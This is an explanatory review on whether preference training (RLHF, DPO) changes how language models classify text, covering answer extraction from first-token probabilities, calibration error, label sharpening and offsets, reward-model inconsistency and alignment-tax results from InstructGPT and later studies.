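# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make a language model less predictable on classification tasks it was not tuned for?

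## What would it mean for a classifier to become less predictable?

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes the model towards answers that people prefer. Developers use it to make better assistants, and the preferences they collect are mostly for helpful, well-written replies. Many people also use the tuned models to classify text, such as by asking which category a product review or social media post belongs to. The question is whether tuning a model to be a better assistant disturbs how it classifies text.

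Text classification means assigning each text to one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative, spam or not spam. A conventional classifier learns from texts labelled by hand, which takes time and money. A language model can often classify texts without these labelled examples. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) tested how well language models could judge from abstracts whether medical articles belonged in a systematic review, on 15 drug-related topics. On a measure of how well a classifier picks out the relevant articles, the best prompts without worked examples averaged above 0.4, while naive Bayes, a simple statistical method trained on labelled abstracts, reached 0.5.

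The prompt can be plain. In *System1-Arena* (2026) it has four parts: a line telling the model that it is a classifier, the input, a question with lettered options, and a request for the label only.

### Two ways of reading the answer

A language model outputs a probability for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, and the researcher has to decide how to turn those probabilities into a label. One way is to let the model write its answer and search the text for a label. The other is to look up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin each permitted label before the model writes anything. In the second method, the researcher adds the probabilities for different spellings of the same label, discards every other token and rescales the totals to sum to one. These totals are the label scores, and the label with the highest score counts as the answer.

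Label scores carry more information than a bare label, so a user who would rather see ten false alarms than miss one case can lower the threshold for an alarm. In Proboszcz and Cichosz's biomedical experiments, scores from first-token probabilities also ranked articles better than the other methods they tried. However, when they wrote, GPT-4.1 was the last series for which OpenAI's programming interface returned token probabilities.

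The two readings can disagree. Suppose the prompt is "Is this review positive or negative? *The plot drags, but I would happily see it again.*" and the model's first word is "Sure" with probability 0.90, "Negative" with 0.06 and "Positive" with 0.04. Comparing label scores ignores "Sure" and gives negative, at 0.60 against 0.40. When the model writes a full response, it usually opens with "Sure", discusses both halves of the review and may well conclude "positive". The label scores describe what the model would answer if its first word were a label, which has a probability of only 0.10 here.

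*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the answer in a model's text differed from the one indicated by its first-token probabilities, using six chat models. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the two answers differed 51.4% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat. Its accuracy was 41.0% by text and 34.9% by first token. For one Mistral model of similar size, the mismatch was 10.2% and the two accuracies were nearly equal. Conversational openings and refusals each caused some of the mismatches. Llama2-7b-Chat declined to answer any question in the "moral scenario" subject, although its first-token probabilities still yielded a letter for each.

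Newer models still have this problem. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quoted an exam question to a model and asked it to forecast how many readers in a hundred would answer correctly, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as replies. In one example, Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on the letter A because it was about to answer the exam question itself. The five permitted numbers together received about five parts in a trillion of the probability, yet rescaling still turned them into a plausible-looking forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts predicted readers' success no better than chance. They improved when the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". Guo and colleagues recommend recording the option mass, the total probability on the permitted answers before rescaling.

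Smaller discrepancies arise even when the model gives a label immediately. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives an example in which one label has two spellings, each with probability 0.25, and another has a single spelling with probability 0.40. The first label is more probable, with a total of 0.50, but a model that always writes its most likely token will write the second. Labels that take several tokens can also cause a discrepancy. SUPPORTS takes three tokens in the Llama models used in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), and in rare cases the most likely first token pointed to one label while the most likely complete label was the other.

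Searching the text for an answer can give different results depending on the search rule. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three search rules to the same set of answers to maths problems and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%. The search is harder when a model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning may mention several candidate answers. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows that the spread of extracted answers changes with the extraction method.

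Preference training for conversation changes how replies begin, so first-token scores can shift a lot while the verdict at the end of the reply stays the same. Measured stability also depends on whether the answer is read from the first token or from the written reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models' written answers held up better under altered prompts than their first-token answers did. A comparison of a model before and after training therefore has to read answers the same way both times, and ideally reports results for both methods.

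### The stages of training

The developer first pre-trains the network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to follow requests, so a user who wants a label writes a prompt that a label would complete, such as a review followed by "Sentiment:".

The next step is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers.

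The next stage is preference training, for which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic RLHF recipe, used at OpenAI to build InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score, so that the difference between two scores reflects the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the language model to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the instruction-tuned version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

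Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) describe this stage in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. The reward comes from checking a mathematical result or running a program against its tests, not from human preferences. A released chat model has had instruction tuning, usually preference training, and may have had this stage too.

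Classification made up 3.5% of the prompts behind Ouyang and colleagues' reward model, compared with 45.6% for open-ended generation and 11.2% for brainstorming. Classification and question answering together came to about 18%. The whole set held some 33,000 prompts, so perhaps a thousand concerned classification of any kind, and a given labelling scheme for hate speech or news topics may not appear among them. These figures describe one company's data from 2022, but the reason behind them is general. People use preference comparisons when they cannot write down what a good answer is. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives humour as an example. A sentiment label has a right answer that a developer can train on directly, and ranking nine responses that all say "negative" would teach the reward model very little.

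Even if the feedback covers few classification tasks, tuning may change how the model labels text, because the same network produces both essays and labels. Chaudhari and colleagues also warn that a reward model trained on limited feedback assigns inaccurate values to inputs unlike those it has seen.

### Four meanings of "less predictable"

A user who complains that a classifier has become less predictable might mean that its accuracy, the share of items it labels correctly, has fallen.

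The user might also mean that they can no longer use the classifier's scores to distinguish good labels from doubtful ones. A model is well calibrated when its scores match how often its labels are correct, so that about 80% of labels with a score of 0.8 are correct. A firm that sends only low-scoring items to human reviewers depends on good calibration.

A third complaint is about label flips, where the same review goes from positive to negative because the user reworded the instruction or reordered the examples in the prompt. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five worked examples in five different orders, and accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. At least 34% of the questions must have received different answers under the worst and best orders. Labels can also flip when accuracy stays the same. Two wordings that each give 80% accuracy on a two-label task can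 disagree on up to 40% of the items if they lead to mistakes on different items.

Finally, the answer may change between runs of the same prompt. Usually this is by design, because chat systems often draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability. The probabilities themselves can also vary between runs. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), one run of a query assigned 90% to a score of three stars and 10% to four, and another run of the identical query assigned 82% and 18%.

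These four properties can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might give its preferred label a score of 0.70 on every item in a two-label task and be right on 70% of the items. Doubling the log-odds between the labels (the logarithm of the ratio of their scores) raises that score to about 0.84. This is an example of sharpening, which makes scores more extreme without changing which label scores highest.

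| Meaning | Measure | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy | Items with the correct top label | 70% | 70% |
| Worse calibration | Gap between score and share correct | 0 | 0.14 |
| Label flips | Items whose top label changes with the wording | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Different answers on repeated runs | Pairs of random draws that disagree | 42% | 26% |

The row for label flips holds only if the sharpening is equally strong under every wording. The sharpening has made the model both more repeatable and worse calibrated, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal either change.

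*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It measures consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, which it defines as how well an agent's confidence matches its success. An agent that fails a task every time gets the highest consistency score, because its behaviour never varies. Across 15 models, the paper found that gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that some models with high scores on multiple-choice questions changed their answers when the researchers altered the answer choices.

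### Expected calibration error

Calibration needs a number before anyone can claim that it has got worse, and the usual one is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher takes the score of each item's preferred label as the model's confidence and sorts the items into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. In each bin the gap is the difference between the share of correct labels and the average confidence, ignoring the sign. ECE is the average gap, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

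ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin ÷ all items) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model labels 200 items. On 100 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 70 right, a gap of 0.2 between confidence and accuracy. On the other 100 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 60 right, so the gap is zero. Each bin holds half the items, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The choice of bins can change ECE substantially. If the model in the example also gets 70 right in the second group, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, and ECE is 0.15. If all 200 items go in a single bin, average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.70, which gives an ECE of only 0.05. The figure is lower because overconfidence in one group offsets underconfidence in the other. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning never overstates the true calibration error and can severely understate it. *Measuring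 Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) adds that the original definition of ECE doesn't specify how to draw the bins or how to treat more than two classes. ECE figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

A classifier can also have a low ECE without being useful. On a set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a model that answers "positive" every time with a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero.

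### The main difficulty with the evidence

Ideally, a study of how preference training affects any of these measures would test a model just before and just after that stage. Most studies instead compare a base model with a chat model, because those are the two versions available to download. That comparison measures the combined effect of instruction tuning and preference training.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma4-31B on grade-school maths problems. The base version spread its probability fairly widely over possible first tokens, while the instruction-tuned release put 0.995 on a single token. Tuning concentrated the probabilities, but the comparison doesn't show which stage of tuning was responsible. Finding no difference between a base model and its tuned release wouldn't rule out an effect from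 either stage, since instruction tuning could lower accuracy by three points and preference training could restore them.

The prompt format often changes along with the model, because chat models expect special markers around each message and base models do not. Verma reports that the same weights scored between 75.2% and 77.2% on MMLU under three suitable set-ups, but 21.1% with the chat format when the scorer looked for an answer letter in the first position. The corresponding gap was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model, so no standard correction exists.

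Comparing matched checkpoints avoids both problems. These are versions of one model saved just before and just after a training stage, and tested with the same prompts and the same way of reading the answer. Developers can make this comparison if they save the intermediate version, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they evaluated their instruction-tuned and preference-trained models separately. Outside researchers can make it only if the developer releases that version or they do the training themselves.

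## How could preference training change labels on a task it never covered?

The RLHF objective has an exact mathematical solution. We can use it to calculate how far a model's label scores would move if training reached that solution, even for two labels that no annotator ever compared.

### The optimum of RLHF

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity that RLHF maximises as:

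average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The starting model is usually the instruction-tuned version. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the answers that the new model produces, so it is zero when the two models are identical. The developer chooses β, and a small β makes it cheap to move away. The best possible model gives each answer

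new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt sum to one.

To see why, take an answer's reward and subtract β × log(new ÷ old), which is that answer's share of the penalty. At the optimum this net value is the same for every answer. If one answer had a higher net value than another, shifting a little probability towards it would improve the total. Setting the net values of labels A and B equal and rearranging gives

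log(new A ÷ new B) = log(old A ÷ old B) + (reward of A − reward of B) ÷ β

Because Z cancels, the log-odds between two labels change by the difference in their rewards divided by β, regardless of the rewards for other answers. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO targets the same optimum, using a reward implied by the preference pairs.

Under the formula, preference training can make a model less likely to answer with a label without changing the relative probabilities of the labels. In the film review example from the previous section, the model opened with "Sure" with probability 0.90, "Negative" with 0.06 and "Positive" with 0.04. Suppose the reward model scores every chatty reply 0.2 above either bare label, and β is 0.1. If all the chatty replies count as one answer, its probability rises to about 0.985, and the labels' combined probability falls from 0.10 to 0.015. The rescaled label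 scores are still 0.60 and 0.40 because both labels have the same reward.

### Rewards for answers nobody compared

A reward model scores any answer to any prompt, including "negative" as the answer to a product review. On unfamiliar tasks, the score depends on whatever the model learned from other tasks, so it would be a coincidence if different labels received equal rewards.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied one-token answers, the closest thing to labels. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000) as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model scored "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were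 fragments of computer code. Training with two reward models built for similar purposes could therefore shift the probabilities of the same two labels in different directions.

Even a small difference in reward between two labels can matter. Reward models are commonly trained on the assumption that if two answers' rewards differ by d, a person prefers the higher-scoring one with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)). A gap of 0.05 then means a preference of 51.2%, close to a coin toss. But with β at 0.1, dividing the gap by β shifts the log-odds by 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 1.65. Training a reward model on comparisons of essays and advice does little to make its rewards for sentiment labels accurate to within 0.05.

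A gap of 0.05 can also be small or large relative to the spread of a reward model's scores. In Christian and colleagues' results, the variance of the scores across tokens was about 12 for one model and below 0.001 for another, so the same gap is about 1% of a standard deviation for the first and more than one and a half standard deviations for the second. How far the labels move depends only on the ratio of the gap to β.

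### How closely training follows the formula

Training only approximates the optimum in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate way to reach it, and Rafailov and colleagues give an example of PPO falling short. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could measure both reward and KL divergence. Across 22 runs, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO was given the classifier's scores. Since both methods have the same optimum, PPO had not reached it.

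β may not stay fixed during training either. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust it to keep the KL divergence near a target, so an outsider who knows the initial setting can't simply put it into the formula.

A bigger limitation is that the formula may not hold on an uncovered task, because training maximises an average over only the prompts it uses. If none of those prompts requires a label, the training goal doesn't constrain the labels, and they change only because the same weights produce labels and replies. The formula then describes how training would change the labels if it included such prompts, and the network may or may not generalise in that direction. For DPO the formula holds on every prompt, but only because DPO defines its implied reward by the shift in log-odds, so the formula can't predict that shift in advance.

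The measured effect also depends on whether the label is read from the first token or the complete answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that RLHF usually applies the reward at the end of the completion, so the formula applies to complete answers. The first token "Negative" might be the whole reply or the start of a three-sentence explanation. If explanations of negative verdicts earn higher rewards than explanations of positive ones, the first-token score for "Negative" rises even when the two bare labels earn the same reward.

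Training can also change the odds between answers with equal rewards, even though the formula rules this out. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a toy experiment in which three tokens were equally correct. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, put nearly all the probability on one of them, even when all three started with equal probability. By chance, one token came up more often in the samples, so it received more reinforcement and then came up even more often. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) adds that once an answer becomes rare, training hardly ever reinforces it because it seldom appears in the samples. Both papers study automatically checked rewards. In RLHF, the KL penalty works against this drift, and how much drift remains for labels is an open question.

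### Sharpening and label offset

The movement in the log-odds has two parts with very different effects on a classifier:

new log-odds = s × old log-odds + offset

The sharpening factor s comes from a reward gap that grows in proportion to the starting model's log-odds, so the further ahead a label already was, the more it gains. The label offset comes from a reward gap that is unrelated to the starting model's probabilities for the labels.

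A sharpening of 2.5, which matches the correction that Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found for one RLHF model, multiplies log-odds by 2.5. An item whose preferred label scores 0.70 would go from log-odds of 0.85 to 2.12, which is a score of 0.89. The label stays the same, but a firm that accepts labels above 0.8 and sends the rest to human reviewers would no longer have this item checked. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of only 0.13 is enough to produce this change in log-odds.

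If an item scores 0.55 for "positive" and the reward favours "negative" by 0.05, then with β at 0.1 the log-odds of "positive" fall from 0.20 to −0.30, its score drops to 0.43, and the label flips. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO in their film-review experiment. With β at 0.05, the same reward gap would lower the score to 0.31, while with β at 1 the score would fall only to 0.54 and the label would stay the same.

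| Old score for "positive" | After sharpening by 2.5 | After an offset of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.85 |

There are reasons to expect some of each. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators systematically favour familiar text. Text to which a language model assigns high probability tends to be familiar, so a reward fitted to the annotators' choices may rise with the starting model's log-probability. If the reward contains c times that log-probability, the formula gives sharpening by 1 + c ÷ β, so a c of just 0.15 produces the factor of 2.5 when β is 0.1. In one set-up, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) deliberately uses the base model's log-probability as the entire reward and removes the penalty, which drives the model towards its single most likely response.

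A good reward model would cause sharpening too. If it gives higher rewards to correct labels, and the starting model's preferred label is usually correct, training will make that label more probable on most items. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises another possibility, that reward models learn to favour answers that sound confident.

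Christian and colleagues' results suggest that preference training could create an offset in favour of labels with common names. Common English words earned higher rewards in all ten reward models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing ever, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". This was partly because positive words are more common. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the pattern appeared in two, five and eight models respectively. How common a word is doesn't depend on the review being labelled, so a bonus for common words would push every item towards the label with the more common name. Renaming the labels could then change the results. However, the experiment didn't include a labelling task, and a reward model may treat a word differently when the prompt lists it as an option.

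The formula doesn't guarantee sharpening. If the reward gap mostly opposes the starting model's preferences, the scores move towards 0.5. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes a related point about whole answers: whether the RLHF optimum is more concentrated than human responses depends on the reward, the starting model and the human responses.

### What sharpening does to runs and paraphrases

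If training only sharpens the model's label probabilities, repeated runs agree more often. In the earlier example, sharpening by 2.5 raises the probability that two random draws on the item at 0.70 agree from 0.58 to 0.81. Someone who judged predictability by repeating the same prompt would conclude that preference training had made the model more predictable.

Someone who compared scores across paraphrases might conclude the opposite. If two wordings of an instruction give the same review scores of 0.55 and 0.45 for "positive", those scores become 0.62 and 0.38, so the gap between them more than doubles. The gap shrinks further from the boundary, where scores of 0.95 and 0.90 both end up above 0.99. The average change in the gap therefore depends on how many items are near the boundary.

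Sharpening adds no label flips, because multiplying log-odds by a positive number can't change their sign. The wordings at 0.55 and 0.45 gave different labels before training and still do afterwards. With more than two labels, sharpening also keeps their ranking the same.

The same sharpening can ruin calibration, so a loss of calibration alone is not evidence that a model's labels have become inconsistent. A researcher has to count label flips to show inconsistency.

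### When the offset depends on the wording

An offset can change labels without making the classifier erratic. If the offset is −0.5 in log-odds for every item and every wording, the decision boundary moves by the same amount everywhere, and all items that used to score between 0.50 and 0.62 for "positive" become "negative".

Even this constant offset changes which items are sensitive to wording. Suppose two wordings of a prompt score one review at 0.70 and 0.60 before training, so both label it "positive". After training, the scores are 0.59 and 0.48, and the labels disagree. For another review, the scores are 0.55 and 0.45 before training, so the labels disagree, but afterwards both are "negative". The total number of disagreements rises only if training creates more of them than it removes.

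An offset that varies with the instruction's wording is more troublesome. Suppose the starting model scores a review at 0.55 under two instructions, but the reward gap is 0.02 in favour of "positive" under one and 0.05 in favour of "negative" under the other. With β at 0.1, the scores become 0.60 and 0.43, so training has created a label flip between the two instructions.

This requires the gap between the labels' rewards to change with the wording. A clumsy instruction that lowers the reward of every answer equally doesn't change the optimal policy, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimum is unaffected by any shift in reward that depends only on the prompt.

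There is good evidence that reward gaps change with wording, at least for longer answers. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered pairs of better and worse answers from a standard test of reward models in 28 ways, most of which kept the meaning. When a language model paraphrased the prompts and answers, a conventionally trained reward model's accuracy at picking the better answer fell by 5.0 percentage points on ordinary chat, 6.6 on harder chat, 11.8 on safety and 4.9 on reasoning. In each category, the share of pairs whose ranking changed must be at least as large as the drop in accuracy, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy figure.

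Rewording a labelling prompt might change a reward model's scores less than Wu and colleagues' test did, because they reworded the answers along with the prompts, whereas a user who rewrites an instruction normally keeps the labels "positive" and "negative". In Christian and colleagues' study, where only the prompt changed, the scores for answers to "the greatest thing ever" and "the best thing ever" correlated highly in all ten models. But a high correlation across a whole vocabulary mostly reflects the distance between good answers and nonsense, so the gap between two sensible labels could still shift by a few hundredths.

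### From an inconsistent reward model to the trained model

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested whether such faults carry over into the model that RLHF produces. They first measured the faults with a benchmark that pairs instructions that look alike but need different answers, such as a question about the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the same question about additive ones. A consistent reward model should score the right answer to an instruction above the answer to the other instruction, and should score each answer higher when it is paired with the instruction it answers.

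The researchers trained reward models from LLaMa-7B in the usual way on four datasets for question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. The models identified the right answer 53.6% of the time and the right instruction 49.4% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Three of the researchers, deciding by majority vote on 100 examples, scored 82.8% and 81.7% respectively. The reward models were 75.6% accurate on ordinary test pairs, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem.

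The team then used RLHF to train two language models on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They trained one with the standard reward model and the other with a more consistent one. Human raters judged replies to 500 questions, and GPT-4 scored the models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of demanding prompts.

| Measure | Standard reward model | More consistent reward model |
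|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 2.39 | 3.18 |

The gain in usefulness was statistically significant, while relevance and factuality changed little. The evidence that consistency caused the gain is weaker. According to the main text, the better reward model received extra training on contrasting instructions, but an appendix describes a different method, which replaces words in the training answers with synonyms. Extra training could also have improved the reward model in other ways. Only one language model was trained per condition, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training.

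For classification, the study supports the general claim that flaws in a reward model carry over to the model trained on it. But the inconsistency it studies differs from sensitivity to paraphrase, because the paired instructions differ in meaning. A reward model could score near chance on them by ignoring the instruction or by reacting erratically to it. For example, if two reviews end "I would gladly see it again" and "I would hardly see it again", a reward model that missed the difference would give both the same reward gap between labels, and so the same offset. Only erratic reactions would create new label flips between wordings.

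Wu and colleagues' follow-up experiment deals more directly with paraphrase. They trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase, which cut the accuracy lost to paraphrasing from 5.0 points to 1.4 on ordinary chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety. The loss barely changed on harder chat and grew slightly on reasoning. They then used the reward model to pick the best of 64 replies, either as the final output or as a training example. A language model judging the quality of the replies preferred the results to those from a standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. But neither team gave its trained models a labelling task or counted how often their answers changed when the prompt was reworded.

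## Does the model classify less accurately, or lean towards certain labels?

Preference training has lowered accuracy on some classification tasks and raised it on others. The clearest losses are in small models from 2022. There is little direct evidence on whether preference training makes a model favour certain labels. Most research in this area measures the broader "alignment tax", the loss of ability on ordinary language tasks when a model is trained to be a better assistant. Ouyang and colleagues reported such losses for InstructGPT, but the largest were mostly in reading comprehension and translation, where the model writes its own answer instead of choosing a label.

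### Classification results for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested base GPT-3, their instruction-tuned models and their preference-trained models at sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Three of the tests have two possible answers. In SST, the model labels each of 872 snippets as positive or negative. RTE has 277 questions about whether a statement follows from a passage. WSC has 104 questions about which noun a pronoun refers to, and the model answers by writing the noun. This table gives the percentage correct when the prompt included 15 worked examples.

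| Task | Size | Base | Instruction-tuned | PPO | PPO with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1.3B | 84.2 | 90.9 | 79.4 | 83.8 |
| SST | 6B | 93.0 | 93.3 | 88.0 | 92.3 |
| SST | 175B | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| RTE | 1.3B | 58.5 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 54.5 |
| RTE | 6B | 68.2 | 65.7 | 58.5 | 69.7 |
| RTE | 175B | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| WSC | 1.3B | 58.7 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
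| WSC | 6B | 65.4 | 62.5 | 59.6 | 67.3 |
| WSC | 175B | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |

On sentiment, the PPO models scored 11.5 points below the instruction-tuned ones at the smallest size and 5.3 points below at the middle size. With 872 snippets, gaps that large are unlikely to come from the choice of test items. The largest PPO model scored 0.8 points higher than its instruction-tuned counterpart. Its 12.5-point drop on WSC is larger than either sentiment drop, but amounts to only 13 questions.

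Across all three tests, each run with and without worked examples, the PPO models scored higher than the instruction-tuned models in ten of 18 comparisons and lower in eight. Whether PPO raises or lowers the score can depend on the prompt. On RTE, the 6B PPO model scored 19 points higher than the instruction-tuned version without worked examples, but 7 points lower with them. The instruction-tuned version had scored only 51.6% without examples, close to guessing, so there was plenty of room to improve.

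Scores on reading comprehension and translation fell more at the largest size. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions from a passage, the 175B PPO model scored 14 points below the instruction-tuned model, both with and without examples in the prompt. On French-to-English translation, it scored 12.7 points lower without examples and 8.5 lower with them. Both tests compare the model's wording with a reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply scores lower. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", 3 of its 12 words match, and a score based on shared words would be about 0.4 out of 1. Some of the alignment tax on these tasks may therefore reflect a change in style, which matters less when the answer is a single label.

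The checkpoints in these comparisons are closely but not exactly matched. The instruction-tuned models in the table were trained on the demonstration answers 16 times, while the models from which PPO started were trained on them twice, with 10% pre-training text mixed in. Part of any gap could come from these differences.

### Mixing in pre-training text

Ouyang and colleagues' remedy was to keep some of the original training going during RLHF. Their modified method, PPO-ptx, adds one term to the quantity that RLHF maximises:

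γ × average log-probability of pre-training text

This term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text well, so each update optimizes for both goals. A γ of 27.8 worked well at all three sizes.

With worked examples in the prompt, this recovered more than 4 points on sentiment at both smaller sizes and brought the largest model's WSC score back from 65.4% to 78.8%. The largest model also returned to its base score on SQuAD. But the smallest model was still 7 points below its instruction-tuned counterpart on sentiment, and scores on translation and one reading-comprehension test remained below the base model's.

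A stronger KL penalty worked less well than adding pre-training text. In experiments with the smallest model, the team raised β to 2, a hundred times its default, and the reading-comprehension losses still didn't fully disappear, while the reward fell significantly. A likely reason is that the KL penalty only restrains the model on the prompts used in RLHF, whereas pre-training text covers far more subjects and formats. However, the amount of pre-training text the team chose to add doubled the training time.

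Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained assistants with RLHF at Anthropic, found that small models lost accuracy on public language tests while large ones gained. InstructGPT's sentiment results follow the same pattern, but its SQuAD results without worked examples show the opposite. The smallest PPO model scored 8.5 points above the instruction-tuned model of the same size, and the largest scored 14 points below its counterpart. Larger models can therefore still do worse on particular tasks after RLHF.

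### Averaging the weights before and after

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) made a matched comparison of the same model before and after RLHF. They instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, saved it, and then trained it towards helpful and harmless answers. Their main method samples several replies to each prompt, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the model on those replies. As the reward rose, performance on reading comprehension and translation steadily declined. Accuracy on common-sense questions, most of them multiple-choice, first rose and then fell.

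A developer can therefore see a gain or a loss depending on when training stops. Similarly, when Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of PPO-ptx training for their smallest model, its reading-comprehension scores began above the base model's and ended slightly below them.

Lin and colleagues then compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. The most effective was also one of the simplest. It averages each weight in the network across the two saved versions:

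new weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

If α is 0.5 and training moved a weight from 0.2 to 0.6, the averaged model uses 0.4. All the remedies reduced reward somewhat, but for a given reward, averaging preserved more of the model's other abilities than nearly every alternative. The researchers think this is because the versions from before and after training rely on partly different features of the text, and the averaged network can use both sets. They also developed a form of averaging that uses different values of α for different layers, and extended the experiments to Mistral-7B and to DPO.

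Averaging also compared well with replaying pre-training text, which resembles the InstructGPT remedy. Replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the RLHF data. That much text was still only about 0.01% of the pre-training data. Averaging needs no pre-training data, which is useful because developers often don't release theirs.

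Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that a small model can lose accuracy if preference training goes on too long. Multiple-choice questions were the closest task they tested to labelling sentiment, topics or hate speech, none of which they tested directly.

### Evidence from newer models

Recent studies cover newer models but mostly compare base models with their tuned releases. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models' answers reflect how common things are in the United States. A typical question is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. The correct label score for "yes" is the share of 16-year-olds in a national survey who have used it.

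The researchers scored each label by its answer letter and averaged the scores over different orders of the options. A model gets 100 if its probabilities are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's, and zero if they are no closer than a simple guess. For example, if the true share of "yes" answers is 25%, a model that puts 35% on "yes" scores 60, because its error of 10 points is two-fifths of the 25-point error from a fifty-fifty guess.

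The comparison of base and tuned versions used 94 yes-or-no tasks about subjects such as diabetes, drug use and home ownership, broken down by two to five characteristics such as age and income. It covered five pairs of models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 at two sizes, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B. In every pair, the tuned version did at least as well as the base version on average. Tuning raised the score from zero on some tasks and lowered it on others, including some in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 pairs.

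These results are weak evidence that tuning is harmless. When the researchers read label scores, even the best model averaged only 17 out of 100 on the 94 tasks, and a task's score can't go below zero. If the true share is 25%, answers of 60% and 90% both score zero, so tuning could move a model's answer from one to the other without changing its score. Averaging over the order of the options also cancels most of any preference for a particular letter, which is one kind of lean users might notice.

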